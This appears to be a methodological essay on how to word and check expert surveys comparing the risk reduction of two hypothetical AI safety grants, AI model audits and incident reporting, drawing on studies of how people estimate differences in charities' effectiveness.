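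The description should also cover who does the work and for how long. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* describes a blogger's survey that asked readers to value researchers, think tanks and other goods relative to one another. One commenter thought that people who fitted the survey's description of an exceptional researcher could differ in impact by a factor of 10,000 or more. Others asked whether "academics" included doctoral students, and whether some items meant one year of work or a whole career, a difference that could change an answer thirtyfold.

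Estimates meant for a funder should reflect how well the expert expects each programme to go, including the chance that it fails. Uuk and colleagues told experts to assume that everything goes well, which favours whichever programme is more likely to go wrong.

The baseline also needs to be realistic. In Saeri and colleagues' "business as usual" scenario, companies and governments continue their existing practices and add no further AI-specific measures. The definition is clear, but governments and companies will probably add some measures whatever the funder does. If compulsory audits are coming in 2028 anyway, programme A loses much of its benefit while programme B keeps most of its own.

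What other donors would do matters for the same reason. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere told participants to value each grant rather than the project it funded, because some projects could have found the money elsewhere. Suppose the audits would remove 4 basis points of risk and incident reporting 1, but there is an even chance that another donor would pay for the audits if this funder refused. The grant for the audits then removes only 2 basis points on average, and R falls from 4 to 2.

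### The next dollar or the whole programme

A funder adding money to existing programmes should compare how much risk the additional money would remove in each. The first $10 million spent on auditing might remove 4 basis points of risk, and the first $10 million spent on incident reporting might remove 1, but by then the auditors may have examined every important model. If another $1 million would remove 0.1 basis points in either programme, auditing is four times as effective as incident reporting over the first $10 million but equally effective over the next $1 million.

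People confuse typical and marginal value even when the organiser has been careful. In the grantmaking survey, respondents valued a typical graduate of a training programme for AI safety researchers, not the marginal one. A commenter pointed out that this dollar value was four to five times the cost of adding a place, which seems to support expanding the programme. Another objected that this didn't follow, because the extra person admitted would be weaker than the typical graduate.

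The organisers of the February 2026 survey asked about resources "on the current margin" without saying where any extra resources would come from. One commenter guessed that some respondents had assumed the total could grow and answered "more" to everything, while others had assumed a fixed total, in which more for one problem means less for another. Someone who thinks every problem deserves more money, but misaligned AI a little less urgently than the rest, might answer +1 for misaligned AI if the total can grow and −1 if it is fixed. Nobody asked the respondents how they had understood the question. The organisers could have avoided the ambiguity by asking where an extra $10 million from a new donor should go.

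### Overlap between the programmes

Incident reports would also reveal some of the flaws that auditors find. If, for example, the audits alone would remove 40 basis points of risk and incident reporting alone would remove 20, but 15 basis points of each total come from preventing the same failures, the two together would remove 45 basis points, not 60.

| | Audits remove (basis points) | Incident reporting removes (basis points) | Ratio |
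|---|---|---|---|
| Each programme without the other | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| Audits first, then incident reporting | 40 | 5 | 8 |
| Incident reporting first, then audits | 25 | 20 | 1.25 |
| Each programme added to the other | 25 | 5 | 5 |

Experts who agree on all these effects could still give ratios anywhere from 1.25 to 8 if the organiser doesn't mention the other programme. A funder who can afford only one programme, when neither exists, needs the ratio of 2. A funder who has already paid for the audits needs to know that incident reporting would remove only 5 more basis points of risk. The ratio of 5 in the bottom row helps a funder decide which programme to cut, because if both are running, ending the audits would add 25 basis points of risk and ending incident reporting would add 5.

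If we average the two orders, the audits get credit for 32.5 basis points and incident reporting for 12.5, a ratio of 2.6. This average is the Shapley value, a standard way of sharing credit for a joint result. Sempere avoided it because estimating it is "a headache". It is also the wrong number for this funder, because none of the funder's options removes 32.5 basis points.

Programmes can also make each other more effective. If auditors learned from incident reports which weaknesses to look for, the two programmes together might remove 70 basis points. Adding audits to incident reporting would then remove another 50, compared with the 40 that audits remove alone.

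### Expected reductions and expected ratios

Experts are rarely sure how much a programme would achieve, so they also need to know how to handle that uncertainty. Suppose A removes 5 basis points for certain, while B removes either 1 or 9 with equal chance. B's expected reduction, meaning its average weighted by probability, is also 5. The ratio of expected values is therefore 5/5 = 1. The actual ratio, though, will turn out to be either 5/1 or 5/9, and the expected value of that ratio is

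(5/1 + 5/9) / 2 ≈ 2.8

The funder needs R, the ratio of expected values. Funding A lowers the probability of catastrophe by 5 basis points. Funding B does too, because an even chance of removing 1 or 9 basis points lowers the overall probability by 5. Using the expected ratio instead can lead the funder to pick the wrong programme. If A removed only 4 basis points, the expected ratio would still be about 2.2 in A's favour, even though B would remove more risk on average.

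The expected ratio misleads because it gives both cases equal weight, although B removes nine times as much risk in one as in the other. Weighting each ratio by the risk that B removes gives the right answer:

(1 × 5/1 + 9 × 5/9) / (1 + 9) = 1

Expected ratios can contradict each other. If A and B each independently remove either 1 or 9 basis points with equal probability, the expected ratio of A to B is about 2.8, and so is the expected ratio of B to A.

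Sempere ran into this problem when asking participants how many times more valuable one grant was than another. They answered with ranges, but Sempere did not remember making clear whether they should estimate relative values or relative expected values. The ranges were narrow, which may mean that participants were thinking about expected values. An expert with the beliefs above could answer "somewhere between 0.56 and 5" if asked how the programmes will turn out, and "1" if asked about their expected effects.

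Uncertainty about B would be an advantage if the funder could test B cheaply and expand it only if it worked. A staged grant like this is a different proposal from a single $10 million grant, and experts would have to judge it separately.

### Whether clearer definitions help

One item in the grantmaking survey was to "improve US AI policy 5 percentage points". In the results, this was worth as much as 32.5 good video explainers, which one commenter found wildly implausible given the power of the US government. Another commenter thought "5%" was very badly defined. This commenter put the government's competence on existential risk from AI close to zero, so if the item meant a 5% improvement in that competence, the videos could easily beat it.

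The survey did define the phrase. Respondents were to imagine that the distribution of possible US policies kept its spread but that its centre moved from the 50th-percentile outcome to the 55th, by their own standard of a good outcome. On a bell curve, that is about an eighth of a standard deviation. If improving policy by one standard deviation reduces risk by 8 percentage points, this shift reduces it by about 1 percentage point, and if the full standard deviation reduces risk by only 0.8 points, the shift reduces it by about 0.1. The commenter agreed that the definition was clearer but still leaned towards the videos, seeing little difference between policies in that range.

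The item specifies an improvement rather than an action, so respondents have to decide how much policies differ and what makes one good. Their answers don't reveal either judgement. "Give this think tank $5 million" would be easier to picture, and experts would include its effect on policy in their estimates.

The commenter also doubted that definitions could settle much, saying that "any level of clarification would probably wildly swing whatever estimates I give you". But someone else who analysed the raw answers found them fairly coherent. Support for the various kinds of policy work tended to go together, as did support for outreach and for technical research. This was some evidence that the answers were meaningful, but not that the values were right. Sempere likewise suggests that quick relative estimates could help identify disagreements, but recommends slower methods for important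 decisions.

Coherent estimates are not enough, because a respondent who took the 5% to be trivial could be consistent and still be answering a different question from everyone else. If an estimate changes greatly once a term is clarified, the earlier estimate was no basis for a grant. Small flaws in wording matter much less. Knol and colleagues report that slight rewording has changed numerical answers by 4 to 15%, which is minor when experts' ratios differ tenfold.

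Rough answers are most useful before the main exercise. An organiser can collect quick ratios, ask the people whose answers differ most what they were imagining, and add the missing details to the description.

### A specification for the audits and incident reporting

The organiser could hand every expert the following page. All the details are invented.

| Item | What to assume |
|---|---|
| Outcome | More than one million people, anywhere in the world, die within twelve months from an event that probably would not have happened without AI. Include both misuse by people and loss of control over AI systems. |
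| Period | The event begins between 1 July 2027 and 31 December 2035. |
| Baseline | The funder pays for neither programme, and no other donor steps in. Laws, company practices and other safety work develop as you expect. |
| Programme A: audits, $10 million | A new non-profit audits 40 leading AI models over two years, starting on 1 July 2027. Each audit costs $200,000, and management and publication cost $2 million. Auditors test for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Companies take part voluntarily and receive the full findings, while the public receives a summary. The auditors cannot delay a release. |
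| Programme B: incident reporting, $10 million | A new non-profit runs a confidential reporting system for the same two years. Companies and users report harms and near misses. Twenty staff, who cost $8 million, investigate serious reports, warn other companies and publish lessons without details that would help attackers. Software and legal advice cost $2 million. |
| Quality | Both organisations have competent leaders but no track record. Allow for the chance that companies refuse to take part or ignore what they learn. |
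| After the grant | This funder gives no more money. Count any lasting effects until the end of 2035, including the chance that others continue the work. |
| Comparison | Judge A in a world without B, and B in a world without A. Count the effect of the whole $10 million. |
| Uncertainty | For each programme, average the risk reduction over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. Count any increase in risk as a negative reduction. R is A's average divided by B's. |

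This outcome leaves out a permanent loss of human control in which few people die. A funder who cares about that should define it as a second outcome and ask for a separate ratio.

Three or four people who know the field but won't join the panel can test the page. They should think aloud as they read it and choose a ratio, then answer a few comprehension questions. Does incident reporting exist in the world where you judged the audits? (No.) Does a disaster that begins in 2037 count? (No.) If A removes 5 basis points for certain and B removes 1 or 9 with equal chance, what is R? (1.) Such questions are worth including in the main exercise too, because the grantmaking survey excluded 11 of 61 respondents, mostly for failing a comprehension question.

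The organiser should then try the corrected page on somebody new, because corrections can cause new problems. Saeri and colleagues tested their severity scale on six experts who thought aloud. They found that a $10 billion threshold for catastrophic losses was too low, since some risks already caused more damage than that each year. They raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the category below ending at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss fit neither category.

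Knol and colleagues advise against changing the questions once individual interviews have begun, because the experts' answers would no longer be comparable. Jiang and colleagues recommend that experts answer alone, discuss their differences and then answer again. With this procedure, the organiser can still clear up a late misunderstanding for the whole group before the final answers.

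## Wording the question: explicit ratios and tipping points

When the organiser asks experts for the ratio, questions that look interchangeable can produce different numbers. *Donors vastly underestimate differences in charities' effectiveness* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2020) used three question formats to ask Americans to compare the most cost-effective of the charities that help the world's poorest people with a charity of average cost-effectiveness, counting lives saved for the same money. Everyone answered in all three formats. The table puts each format beside a version for the funder's two programmes, with the answers of an invented expert who thinks that R is 4.

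| Format | Question about charities | Question about the programmes | Expert's answer | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tipping point | How much would an average charity need to save as many lives as the best charity saves with $1,000? | How much would incident reporting need to remove as much risk as the audits remove with $10 million? | $40 million | 40 / 10 = 4 |
| Explicit ratio | How many times more cost-effective is the best charity than an average one? | With $10 million each, how many times as much risk would the audits remove as incident reporting? | 4 | None |
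| Two separate costs | What does it cost the best charity to prevent one death? What does it cost an average charity? | What would it cost to remove one basis point of risk through audits? What would it cost through incident reporting? | $2.5 million and $10 million | 10 / 2.5 = 4 |

The explicit-ratio question assumes the least. Both programmes stay at the size that the specification describes, and the answer is R itself.

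Asking for two costs is more demanding. An expert who can't say whether the audits would remove one basis point or fifty can't put a price on a basis point either. If both costs are too low by the same factor, the error cancels in the division, but errors in opposite directions multiply. An expert who sets the cost of the audits three times too low and the cost of incident reporting three times too high gets a ratio nine times too high. Lay people gave similar medians in all three formats, but the largest ratio Caviola and colleagues recorded was 5 from the tipping-point question, 200 from the explicit one and 100,000 from the two costs. A single absurdly small cost in the denominator can produce a ratio that large. It is also easy to divide the wrong way round, since B's cost goes on top because a lower cost is better.

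A tipping-point answer is a sum of money, which is convenient for a funder, but the organiser has to divide it by the right budget to get a ratio. In the example either budget will do, since both are $10 million. Suppose the audits cost $20 million instead and R is still 4. Incident reporting would then need $40 million to match them. Dividing that by the audits' $20 million gives the cost-effectiveness ratio, 2, and dividing it by incident reporting's original $10 million gives R, 4.

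### When the effect does not grow with the budget

Both of these divisions assume that incident reporting's effect grows in proportion to its budget, an assumption the explicit-ratio question avoids. Suppose the effect instead grows with the square root of spending. The programme then needs 4² = 16 times the money to reduce risk four times as much as it does with $10 million. An expert who thinks R is 4 should therefore answer $160 million, and an organiser who divides by $10 million will record a ratio of 16.

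More generally, if a programme's effect is proportional to its budget raised to a power α, and T is the tipping-point answer divided by the original budget, then

T = R^(1/α), so R = T^α

With α = 1 the two ratios are equal, and with α = 0.5 T is the square of R.

Sometimes no amount of money would be enough. Once every AI company files reports and the staff investigate every serious one, there may be nothing useful left to fund. If the programme at that point removes only three times as much risk as it does with $10 million, it can never match the audits. The form should therefore include the option "no amount would be enough". Without it, experts have to leave the box blank or invent a huge number. When Caviola and colleagues put their tipping-point question to 861 members of the effective altruism community, one answer implied a ratio of 10²⁹. The respondent may have been joking, or may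 have had no other way to say "never". That answer alone raised the average ratio to about 10²⁶.

Start-up costs have the opposite effect. In the specification, the incident reporting budget is $2 million for software and legal advice and $8 million for staff. If the effect is proportional to spending on staff, and the $2 million doesn't have to grow, four times the effect costs $2 million + 4 × $8 million = $34 million. The tipping-point ratio is then 34/10 = 3.4, a little below the true ratio of 4.

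The organiser can also turn the question round and ask how much the audits would need to match $10 million of incident reporting. Here are the correct answers to both versions for an expert who thinks R is 4, if the same pattern applies to both programmes:

| How the effect grows with money | Incident reporting's budget to match $10 million of audits | Audit budget to match $10 million of incident reporting | Ratio implied by the audit budget |
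|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | $40 million | $2.5 million | 4 |
| With the square root | $160 million | $0.625 million | 16 |
| In proportion, after $2 million of fixed costs | $34 million | $4 million | 2.5 |
| In proportion up to $30 million, then not at all | No sum is enough | $2.5 million | 4 |

The reversed question is usually easier to answer because the expert imagines a smaller version of a programme that the specification already describes, rather than an incident-reporting system several times larger than anyone has proposed. If the audits remove more risk at full size, some smaller budget will match incident reporting, so the problem in the bottom row disappears. The square-root problem remains, and fixed costs matter more because they take up a larger share of a small budget.

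An organiser who wants to know how quickly returns diminish can ask about that directly. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, which covered 25 people at a meeting of leaders in effective altruism, included a useful question. Respondents imagined that a new donor would support their organisation until its marginal spending was less than half as cost-effective as it is now, and estimated the size of the grant. For incident reporting, the equivalent would be the total budget at which an extra dollar removes half as much risk as an extra dollar does at $10 million. If that budget is m times the original, then

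α = 1 − log 2 / log m

An expert who answers $40 million has m = 4 and α = 0.5. If the same expert gave a tipping point of $160 million, R is 16^0.5 = 4. The correction assumes that a single power describes the programme over the whole range, which is a strong assumption about a hypothetical programme. The correction is better for interpreting a strange answer than for adjusting every answer.

### Other ways to ask for a match

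An organiser can also ask experts to vary something other than money. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* used one extra technical researcher as its unit, so the question was in effect how many researchers equal one policy adviser. A commenter calculated from the medians that a typical AI journalist was worth 1.2 typical technical researchers or 1.7 typical policy people, which makes a policy person worth about 0.7 of a researcher. By the same arithmetic, 93 typical policy people would improve US AI policy by 5 percentage points.

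That last figure assumes that the 93rd policy person achieves as much as the first, which is the tipping-point assumption applied to people instead of dollars. Another commenter wondered whether journalists had scored well because there were still so few of them. For the funder's programmes, the organiser could ask how many of the 40 audits would remove as much risk as all of incident reporting. If every audit is equally useful, an answer of ten implies an R of 4. But sensible auditors would start with the most dangerous models, so an expert who thinks R is 4 might correctly answer five.

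Matching large groups also makes arithmetic errors more likely. Rethink Priorities asked how many people would have to learn about effective altruism, for example from a long article, to be as valuable as 1,000 new and highly engaged members. The median answer was a million, or 1,000 people for each member. The published report twice gives this ratio as 10,000, apparently by mistake, and a reader questioned it in the comments. An online form can prevent such errors by calculating the ratio and asking the expert to confirm it.

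For a longer list of programmes, Rethink Priorities asked respondents to suppose that they valued one, such as outreach to students at leading universities, at "1" and then to give each alternative a number. An organiser can use incident reporting as the reference intervention, with a value of 1, and ask for the audits' value. This is still an explicit-ratio question, but answers such as 0.5, 0 and −2 seem less odd than they do after "how many times".

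Experts can also match the programmes by probability. The expert imagines a choice between certain funding for incident reporting and a chance p that the audits receive their $10 million, with nothing for either programme otherwise. At what p do the two offers remove the same amount of risk on average? Since p × (A's reduction) = B's reduction,

R = 1 / p

so an expert who thinks R is 4 should answer 25%. (If incident reporting is the better programme, the organiser makes the audits certain and varies the chance that incident reporting is funded.) The great advantage is that both programmes keep their $10 million budgets, so diminishing returns don't matter. The probability should be the chance that the money arrives, not the chance that the audits work. The expert has already allowed for failure when estimating A's average effect and would otherwise count it twice.

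People tend to favour a certain benefit over an uncertain one of equal average value. An expert who does this might ask for a 40% chance of the audits, which would lower the calculated R from 4 to 2.5. In the four experiments in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement* (Hershey and Schoemaker, 1985), people's answers when matching by probability were seriously inconsistent with their answers when matching by a certain amount. *Lottery Equivalents* recommends comparing one gamble with another. The organiser could offer a 50% chance of incident reporting and ask what chance of the audits would be equally good. The answer should be 12.5%, which gives R = 50 / 12.5 = 4. Neither option is certain in this version, but many experts will find it a bizarre way to talk about grants.

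Experts who can't name a tipping point can approach it through a series of choices. The organiser first asks whether $10 million of audits would remove more risk than $10 million of incident reporting. If the expert says yes, the organiser raises the incident-reporting budget to $100 million and asks again. Each answer halves the remaining range. The organiser should halve it on a logarithmic scale, to get the same proportional precision for small and large ratios. If the possible ratios run from 1/100 to 100, an expert whose tipping point is $40 million would see incident-reporting budgets of $10 million, $100 million, $32 million, $56 million and $42 million. Those five choices put the ratio between 3.2 and 4.2. Halving the range in ordinary dollars would make the first budget about $500 million, which is a strange opening question for an expert who thinks the programmes are about equally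 effective.

### Open boxes and fixed options

Hardisty, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *How to measure time preferences*, had people compare $300 now with a larger sum later by filling in a blank, working through a fixed list of choices, or making stepwise choices. In the first study, the later sums went up to $85,000, and the median person using the list valued $300 now about as much as $777 in a year, compared with $525 for people who filled in a blank. In the second study, the list stopped at $10,000 and the results reversed, with about $546 from the list and $822 from the blank. (These sums are converted from the published annual discount rates.) The samples and delays also differed, but the researchers attributed the reversal mostly to the range of options. Participants also gave different answers when the same list ran from high to low instead of low to high.

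These were preferences about money. Experts may have firmer opinions about a ratio, but few will have thought about the ratio between audits and incident reporting before the organiser asks. A list of options running 1, 1.5, 2, 3 and "5 or more" makes 2 look moderate, while one running 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 makes 2 look like hardly any difference. Letting experts enter their own number avoids suggesting a range.

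Stepwise choices didn't solve the problem, and they had other drawbacks. The second study's series repeatedly halved a range that began at $200 to $15,000, so everyone's first choice was between $300 now and $7,600 later. People who made these choices took a median of 10.6 minutes over the survey, compared with 6.3 for those who filled in blanks, and 10% dropped out, compared with none. On the questions about gains, 13% at first gave answers that were inconsistent over time, while nobody who filled in blanks did. In the first study, choices did predict some real behaviour better than blanks did, including whether people smoked. That would help someone predict what experts will choose, but the funder wants to know what they believe. Stepwise choices are therefore best kept for experts who can't come up with an answer when given an open box.

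### Small changes of wording

"Four times as much" is unambiguous, but "four times more" can also mean five times as much. CJR's *Times Up* (2009), a column on language for journalists, gives the example of $100 that becomes "three times more", which could be $300 or, if the reader adds the increase to the original, $400. Scientific American's *The Mathematical Phrase that Melts My Brain* prefers the second reading but advises writers to avoid the phrase. The two readings always differ by 1, which hardly changes a ratio of 100 but turns 1.5 into 2.5, so the ambiguity matters most when the expert thinks the programmes are nearly equal. Caviola and colleagues' explicit question used "times more", as did a similar question that the Happier Lives Institute put to 1,999 Americans in 2025.

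The institute also asked about happiness instead of lives saved, and about all charities instead of those that help the poorest. It acknowledges that these changes might explain why its result differed somewhat from the earlier one. A funder who wants to compare this year's panel with last year's should keep the wording identical, even if someone has since suggested a better one.

Which programme comes first can also matter. *Asking comparative questions* (Wänke, Schwarz and Noelle-Neumann, 1995) discusses a survey in which 45% of respondents called traffic the larger source of air pollution when they compared traffic with industry, but only 24% did when they compared industry with traffic. The effect doesn't seem to happen with every comparison, since two later attempts to repeat a similar experiment from 1989 found nothing beyond chance. Nobody knows whether experts comparing safety programmes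 would show it, so the organiser should show the audits first to half of them and incident reporting first to the other half. This takes no extra effort, and a large difference between the halves would be a warning that the order affected the answers.

Experts also need a way to say that the organiser has ranked the programmes in the wrong order. Caviola and colleagues excluded participants who rated the average charity above the best one, which was reasonable because the description had already established which was better. An expert who prefers incident reporting to the audits has not made that kind of mistake, and excluding them would push the panel's ratio up. Some people who mean "B is twice as good" will also type 2 when they should type 0.5. Asking which programme is better before asking by how much is safer.

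The question also needs separate answer options for "worse than the other programme" and "harmful". *Supplementary Information for Donors Vastly Underestimate Differences in Charities' Effectiveness* describes an experiment in which people divided $100 between arthritis research and a less effective cancer charity. The researchers then asked whether giving more of the $100 to the cancer charity would save fewer units of health, and 118 of 303 people wrongly answered no. The researchers suspect that these people thought the question was whether the cancer charity did harm. An expert could likewise read "incident reporting reduces risk less" as a claim that it increases risk.

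An organiser who wants to know how sure the experts are can ask each for a 90% interval, meaning two figures that the expert is 90% sure the answer lies between. The interval should cover the expert's uncertainty about R itself, not about how the two programmes will turn out. The organiser could ask, "If you spent a month studying both programmes and then gave a new best estimate of this ratio, between which two numbers are you 90% sure it would fall?" An expert who leans towards the audits without much confidence might answer 0.5 to 20. The form should say that numbers below 1 are allowed and mean that the other programme is better. An expert who fears that one programme might raise risk on average should state the probability of that separately, because a range of positive ratios cannot include that possibility.

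### A default set of questions

For two programmes with equal budgets, the following questions should be enough. The form fills in the names, and the ratio box is open.

1. On average, would the audits lower the risk, leave it unchanged or raise it? What about incident reporting?
2. If both would lower the risk, which would lower it more, or would they lower it equally?
3. How many times as much risk would the better programme remove as the other one? Give your best estimate and a 90% interval.
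4. (Later.) Suppose the less effective programme receives $10 million. How much money would the more effective one need to remove the same amount of risk? Assume that its managers know the budget from the start.

The organiser uses the answer to the third question, which asks for the ratio explicitly. If the expert prefers incident reporting, R is the reciprocal of that answer. An expert who thinks that either programme has no effect or raises risk skips the last two questions and estimates each programme's effect in basis points instead.

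The fourth question, the reversed tipping point, is a check on the third. It begins with the weaker programme, asks for dollars instead of a multiple, and avoids the phrase "how many times less", which has no clear meaning. It should come later because people carry an answer from one format into the next. In *Analog scale, magnitude estimation, and person trade-off as measures of health utility*, Baron, Wu and colleagues (2001) asked how many times as bad it is to be blind and deaf as to be blind, and how many people cured of blindness would be as good as ten cured of both. When the two kinds of question alternated, answers to the second kind became more like answers to the first. Hardisty and colleagues similarly found that people who had already worked through the choices filled in higher amounts.

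The questions about how much of the total risk comes from loss of control and how much from misuse can go between the ratio question and the tipping-point question. Even so, an expert with only one pair to judge may remember answering 4 and just divide $10 million by 4. Agreement between the two answers is therefore weak evidence that the expert's ratio is sound, but a large disagreement is a good reason to ask follow-up questions.

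A single check is a compromise between testing consistency and keeping the survey short. Several people who took the Rethink Priorities survey found it hard and rushed, with 30 minutes to complete it. One reader suggested asking about three causes in pairs to see whether the three ratios were consistent. Rethink Priorities agreed that repeated questions would help but noted that respondents already thought the survey was too long.

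To apply the check, the organiser divides $10 million by the fourth answer and compares the result with the third answer. If the two ratios are within a factor of two of each other, the organiser keeps the explicit ratio. Otherwise, the organiser shows the expert both answers and asks what explains the difference. The threshold of two is a judgement call. With it, the organiser would accept the answers of the expert in the earlier table who allowed for fixed costs and so implied a ratio of 2.5 instead of 4, but would question the expert who implied 16.

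Suppose an expert says that the audits remove four times as much risk, and later that $500,000 of audits would match $10 million of incident reporting, which implies a ratio of 20. There are three likely outcomes:

- The expert explains that the first two audits would cover the most dangerous models and do much of the good. Both answers can then be right, and the organiser keeps the 4.
- The expert finds a mistake, such as a missing zero, or decides on reflection that one answer was wrong. The organiser records the corrected answer and keeps the original on file.
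- The expert can't explain the difference and stands by both answers. The organiser keeps the 4 but marks it as unreliable, so that the funder can see whether the panel's result depends on it.

The organiser shouldn't average 4 and 20, because under diminishing returns they measure different things. The organiser also shouldn't press the expert to make the answers agree, because neither format is reliable enough to correct the other. Baron and Ubel (2002), in *Types of inconsistency in health-state utility judgments*, found inconsistent ratios with both direct judgements and matching. Showing people their inconsistencies does help, though. When Baron and colleagues trained participants to be consistent in one format, the improvement carried over to another. An organiser with a long list of programmes could therefore go through one practice pair with each expert before the real questions.

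## What charity studies found about ratio answers

An expert can answer every version of the question consistently and still give a ratio much too close to 1, a tendency called compression. The evidence closest to the funder's problem comes from surveys in which people estimated how much more good one charity does than another with the same money.

Caviola and colleagues surveyed four groups, including effective altruists (people who try to use evidence to do the most good) and experts on global poverty. Everyone compared the best charity for the world's poorest people with an average one.

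| Group | Number of people | Format | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 168 | Tipping point | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| US adults | 168 | Explicit ratio | 1.5 | 2 | 2.85 |
| US adults | 168 | Two separate costs | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Students at Oxford | 200 | Tipping point | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Effective altruists | 861 | Tipping point | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| Experts | 45 | Explicit ratio | 14 | 100 | 200 |

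At least three-quarters of the lay people answered 4 or less, while about three-quarters of the experts answered 14 or more. US adults who had given to charity in the past year gave about the same ratios as those who hadn't. The experts' mean was 10,857, but one answer of 450,000 accounts for 10,000 of that.

The Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by how much happiness they create per dollar, asked 1,999 Americans how many times better the best charity is than the average one. The median answer was 3, after the institute removed 28 answers of zero because the best charity can't be worse than the average one. Some of those 28 people may have meant that the two were equal, since "0 times more" can mean no difference, but they are too few to move the median much. The institute also cites an Australian survey in which 1,059 people put highly effective global health programmes at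 1.44 times the average. That survey asked for the difference in outcomes as a percentage, which may have encouraged low answers, because anything under 100% is a ratio below 2.

### Why the answers might be so low

Caviola and colleagues suggest several reasons why lay people see so little difference between charities, but did not test them. One is that people confuse effectiveness with low overhead, which means spending a small share of a charity's money on things like offices and management. In *The many obstacles to effective giving*, Caviola, Schubert and Nemirow (2020) found that misconceptions, including some about overhead, made lay donors give less effectively.

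Differences in overhead can't make one ordinary charity many times more effective than another. If one charity spends 10% on overhead and another spends 40%, they have 90 and 60 cents of each dollar left for their programmes, a ratio of 1.5. The large differences come from what the programmes do. Surgery to prevent blindness from trachoma, an eye infection, costs less than $50 by one estimate, while training a guide dog costs about $50,000. *Giving to others* (Plant, McGuire and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of the World Happiness Report, describes an imaginary charity that has no overhead but does almost no good, because its volunteers spend all its money on snacks for billionaires.

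People may also expect charities to resemble businesses. Similar products rarely differ in price by more than a factor of 1.5, because a shop that charged 100 times as much as its competitors would soon close. Donors don't consistently give more to charities that achieve more per dollar, so a very inefficient charity can survive.

A third possibility is that people think too highly of the average charity. The median US adult believed that an average charity could save a life for $150 and the best for $100. At the time, the charity evaluator GiveWell put the cost at about $2,000 for the best charities. To give a ratio of 100, someone who believes the $150 figure would have to believe that the best charity saves a life for $1.50.

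The US adults' other beliefs also left little room for a high ratio. On average they thought that 22% of charities were at least 90% as effective as the very best. Suppose someone believes this, and believes that no charity does harm. Even if the other 78% of charities achieve nothing, the average charity is at least

0.22 × 0.9 ≈ 0.2

times as effective as the best, so the ratio can't be higher than about 5. The low answers may therefore come from a mistaken picture of the charity sector rather than from difficulty with large numbers. (Laboratory studies have found compressed judgements too, in tasks that have nothing to do with charity.)

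### How firmly people held their answers

Lay people gave up their low ratios easily. *Supplementary Information for Donors Vastly Underestimate Differences in Charities' Effectiveness* describes an experiment in which each group of participants read that, according to research, the best charities were 1.05, 1.5, 10 or 100 times as effective as the average. When participants later gave their own estimates, the median in each group was the number that group had read. The researchers suggest that people may not have an explicit belief about the ratio until asked.

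People did have some expectations, though. On a scale of surprise from 1 to 7, the average was 4.5 for a ratio of 1.05, 3.7 for 1.5, 4.8 for 10 and 5.6 for 100. The least surprising ratio, 1.5, was the closest to the usual lay answer, and people found 1.05 too low and 100 too high.

Repeating a number a few minutes after reading it is weak evidence of believing it, and the effect on giving was mixed. In Caviola and colleagues' main experiment on giving, 56% of those who read that the ratio was 100 gave a hypothetical $100 entirely to the better charity, compared with 38% of those who read that it was 1.5. But when people could divide the $100 however they liked, the two groups gave the better charity about $70 and $65, a difference that could easily be chance. These choices are also a poor test of belief, because a donor who only wants to save lives should give the whole $100 to the better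 charity whether the ratio is 1.5 or 100. A donor who splits the money must care about something else, such as fairness.

Another experiment in the supplement is more informative, because the best choice depended on the ratio. Participants had $100 to give to one of five charities. One was among the most effective and the other four were average. They could pay $50 of the money to learn which was which. Suppose they would otherwise have to guess, and count the good that $1 does at an average charity as one unit. If the best charity is R times as effective, then

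- paying for the information and giving the remaining $50 to the best charity does 50R units of good
- giving $100 to a charity chosen at random does 100 × (0.2R + 0.8) = 20R + 80 units on average.

Paying is better if the ratio, R, is above about 2.7. Of the people who read that the ratio was 100, 60% paid, compared with 15% of those who read that it was 1.5, so they apparently understood the number well enough to act on it.

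The Happier Lives Institute's *One year on* (2026) offers some weaker evidence. The institute published an estimate that the best charities are about 150 times as cost-effective as typical ones in rich countries, and expected objections. It received hardly any, even after it raised the estimate to about 1,000, and concluded that people presumably don't hold strongly to the belief that the ratio is low. But people who doubt a number in a long report may not write in.

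If AI safety experts change their ratios as easily as participants in the charity studies did, they may just repeat a typical ratio that the organiser mentions before asking the question.

### Problems with the comparison between groups

The experts answered only the explicit-ratio question, and the effective altruists answered only the tipping-point question. The experts' median of 100 and the effective altruists' median of 50 may therefore differ because of the question format rather than because the groups believe different things. Format can't explain much of the gap between experts and lay people, because the US adults' explicit-ratio median was only a third higher than their tipping-point median, though they may have carried their answer from one format into the next.

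Formats that agree at small ratios can also disagree at large ones. If a charity's effect grows with the square root of its budget, a true ratio of 1.5 gives a tipping-point ratio of 2.25, but a true ratio of 100 gives one of 10,000. This was probably not a serious problem for the effective altruists. Their median answer meant giving an average charity $50,000 instead of $1,000, and most charities could spend that much without running out of useful work.

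Caviola and colleagues also excluded 42 of the original 210 US adults for failing an attention check or rating the average charity above the best one. Removing answers below 1 raises the median, so this can't have caused the low ratios. It hardly raised them either, since even if all 42 had answered below 1, the tipping-point median would still have been between 1.3 and 1.5.

The weakest part of the comparison is its benchmark. Caviola and colleagues treat the experts' median as the best available estimate of the truth, but their 45 experts gave ratios from 1.96 to 450,000. They had warned the experts that the question was written for lay people and might be underspecified. Experts who rated their own expertise more highly did not give significantly different ratios.

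The experts may also have been repeating a number they had already heard. Effective altruists had long claimed that the best charities are 100 times as good as the average, and Plant and colleagues know of no earlier research that tested this. The researchers found some experts through charity evaluation organisations and others through referrals, so several could have learned the figure from the same sources. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence than 45 independent judgements would be.

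### What measurements of the spread show

The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours compared measured cost-effectiveness across health, education, social policy and climate change in *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023). The best-known dataset it used covers 107 health interventions in poor countries. For each $1,000, the top 2.5% of these interventions prevented the loss of about 250 years of healthy life, compared with a mean of 23 years and a median of 5. They were therefore 11 times as good as the mean but about 50 times as good as the median. Across all the large datasets, the top 2.5% were roughly 8 to 20 times as good as the mean and 20 to 200 times as good as the median.

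Neither Caviola and colleagues nor the Happier Lives Institute told people whether "average" meant the mean or the median. An expert thinking of the median could reasonably answer 100, while another thinking of the mean could answer 15 from the same data.

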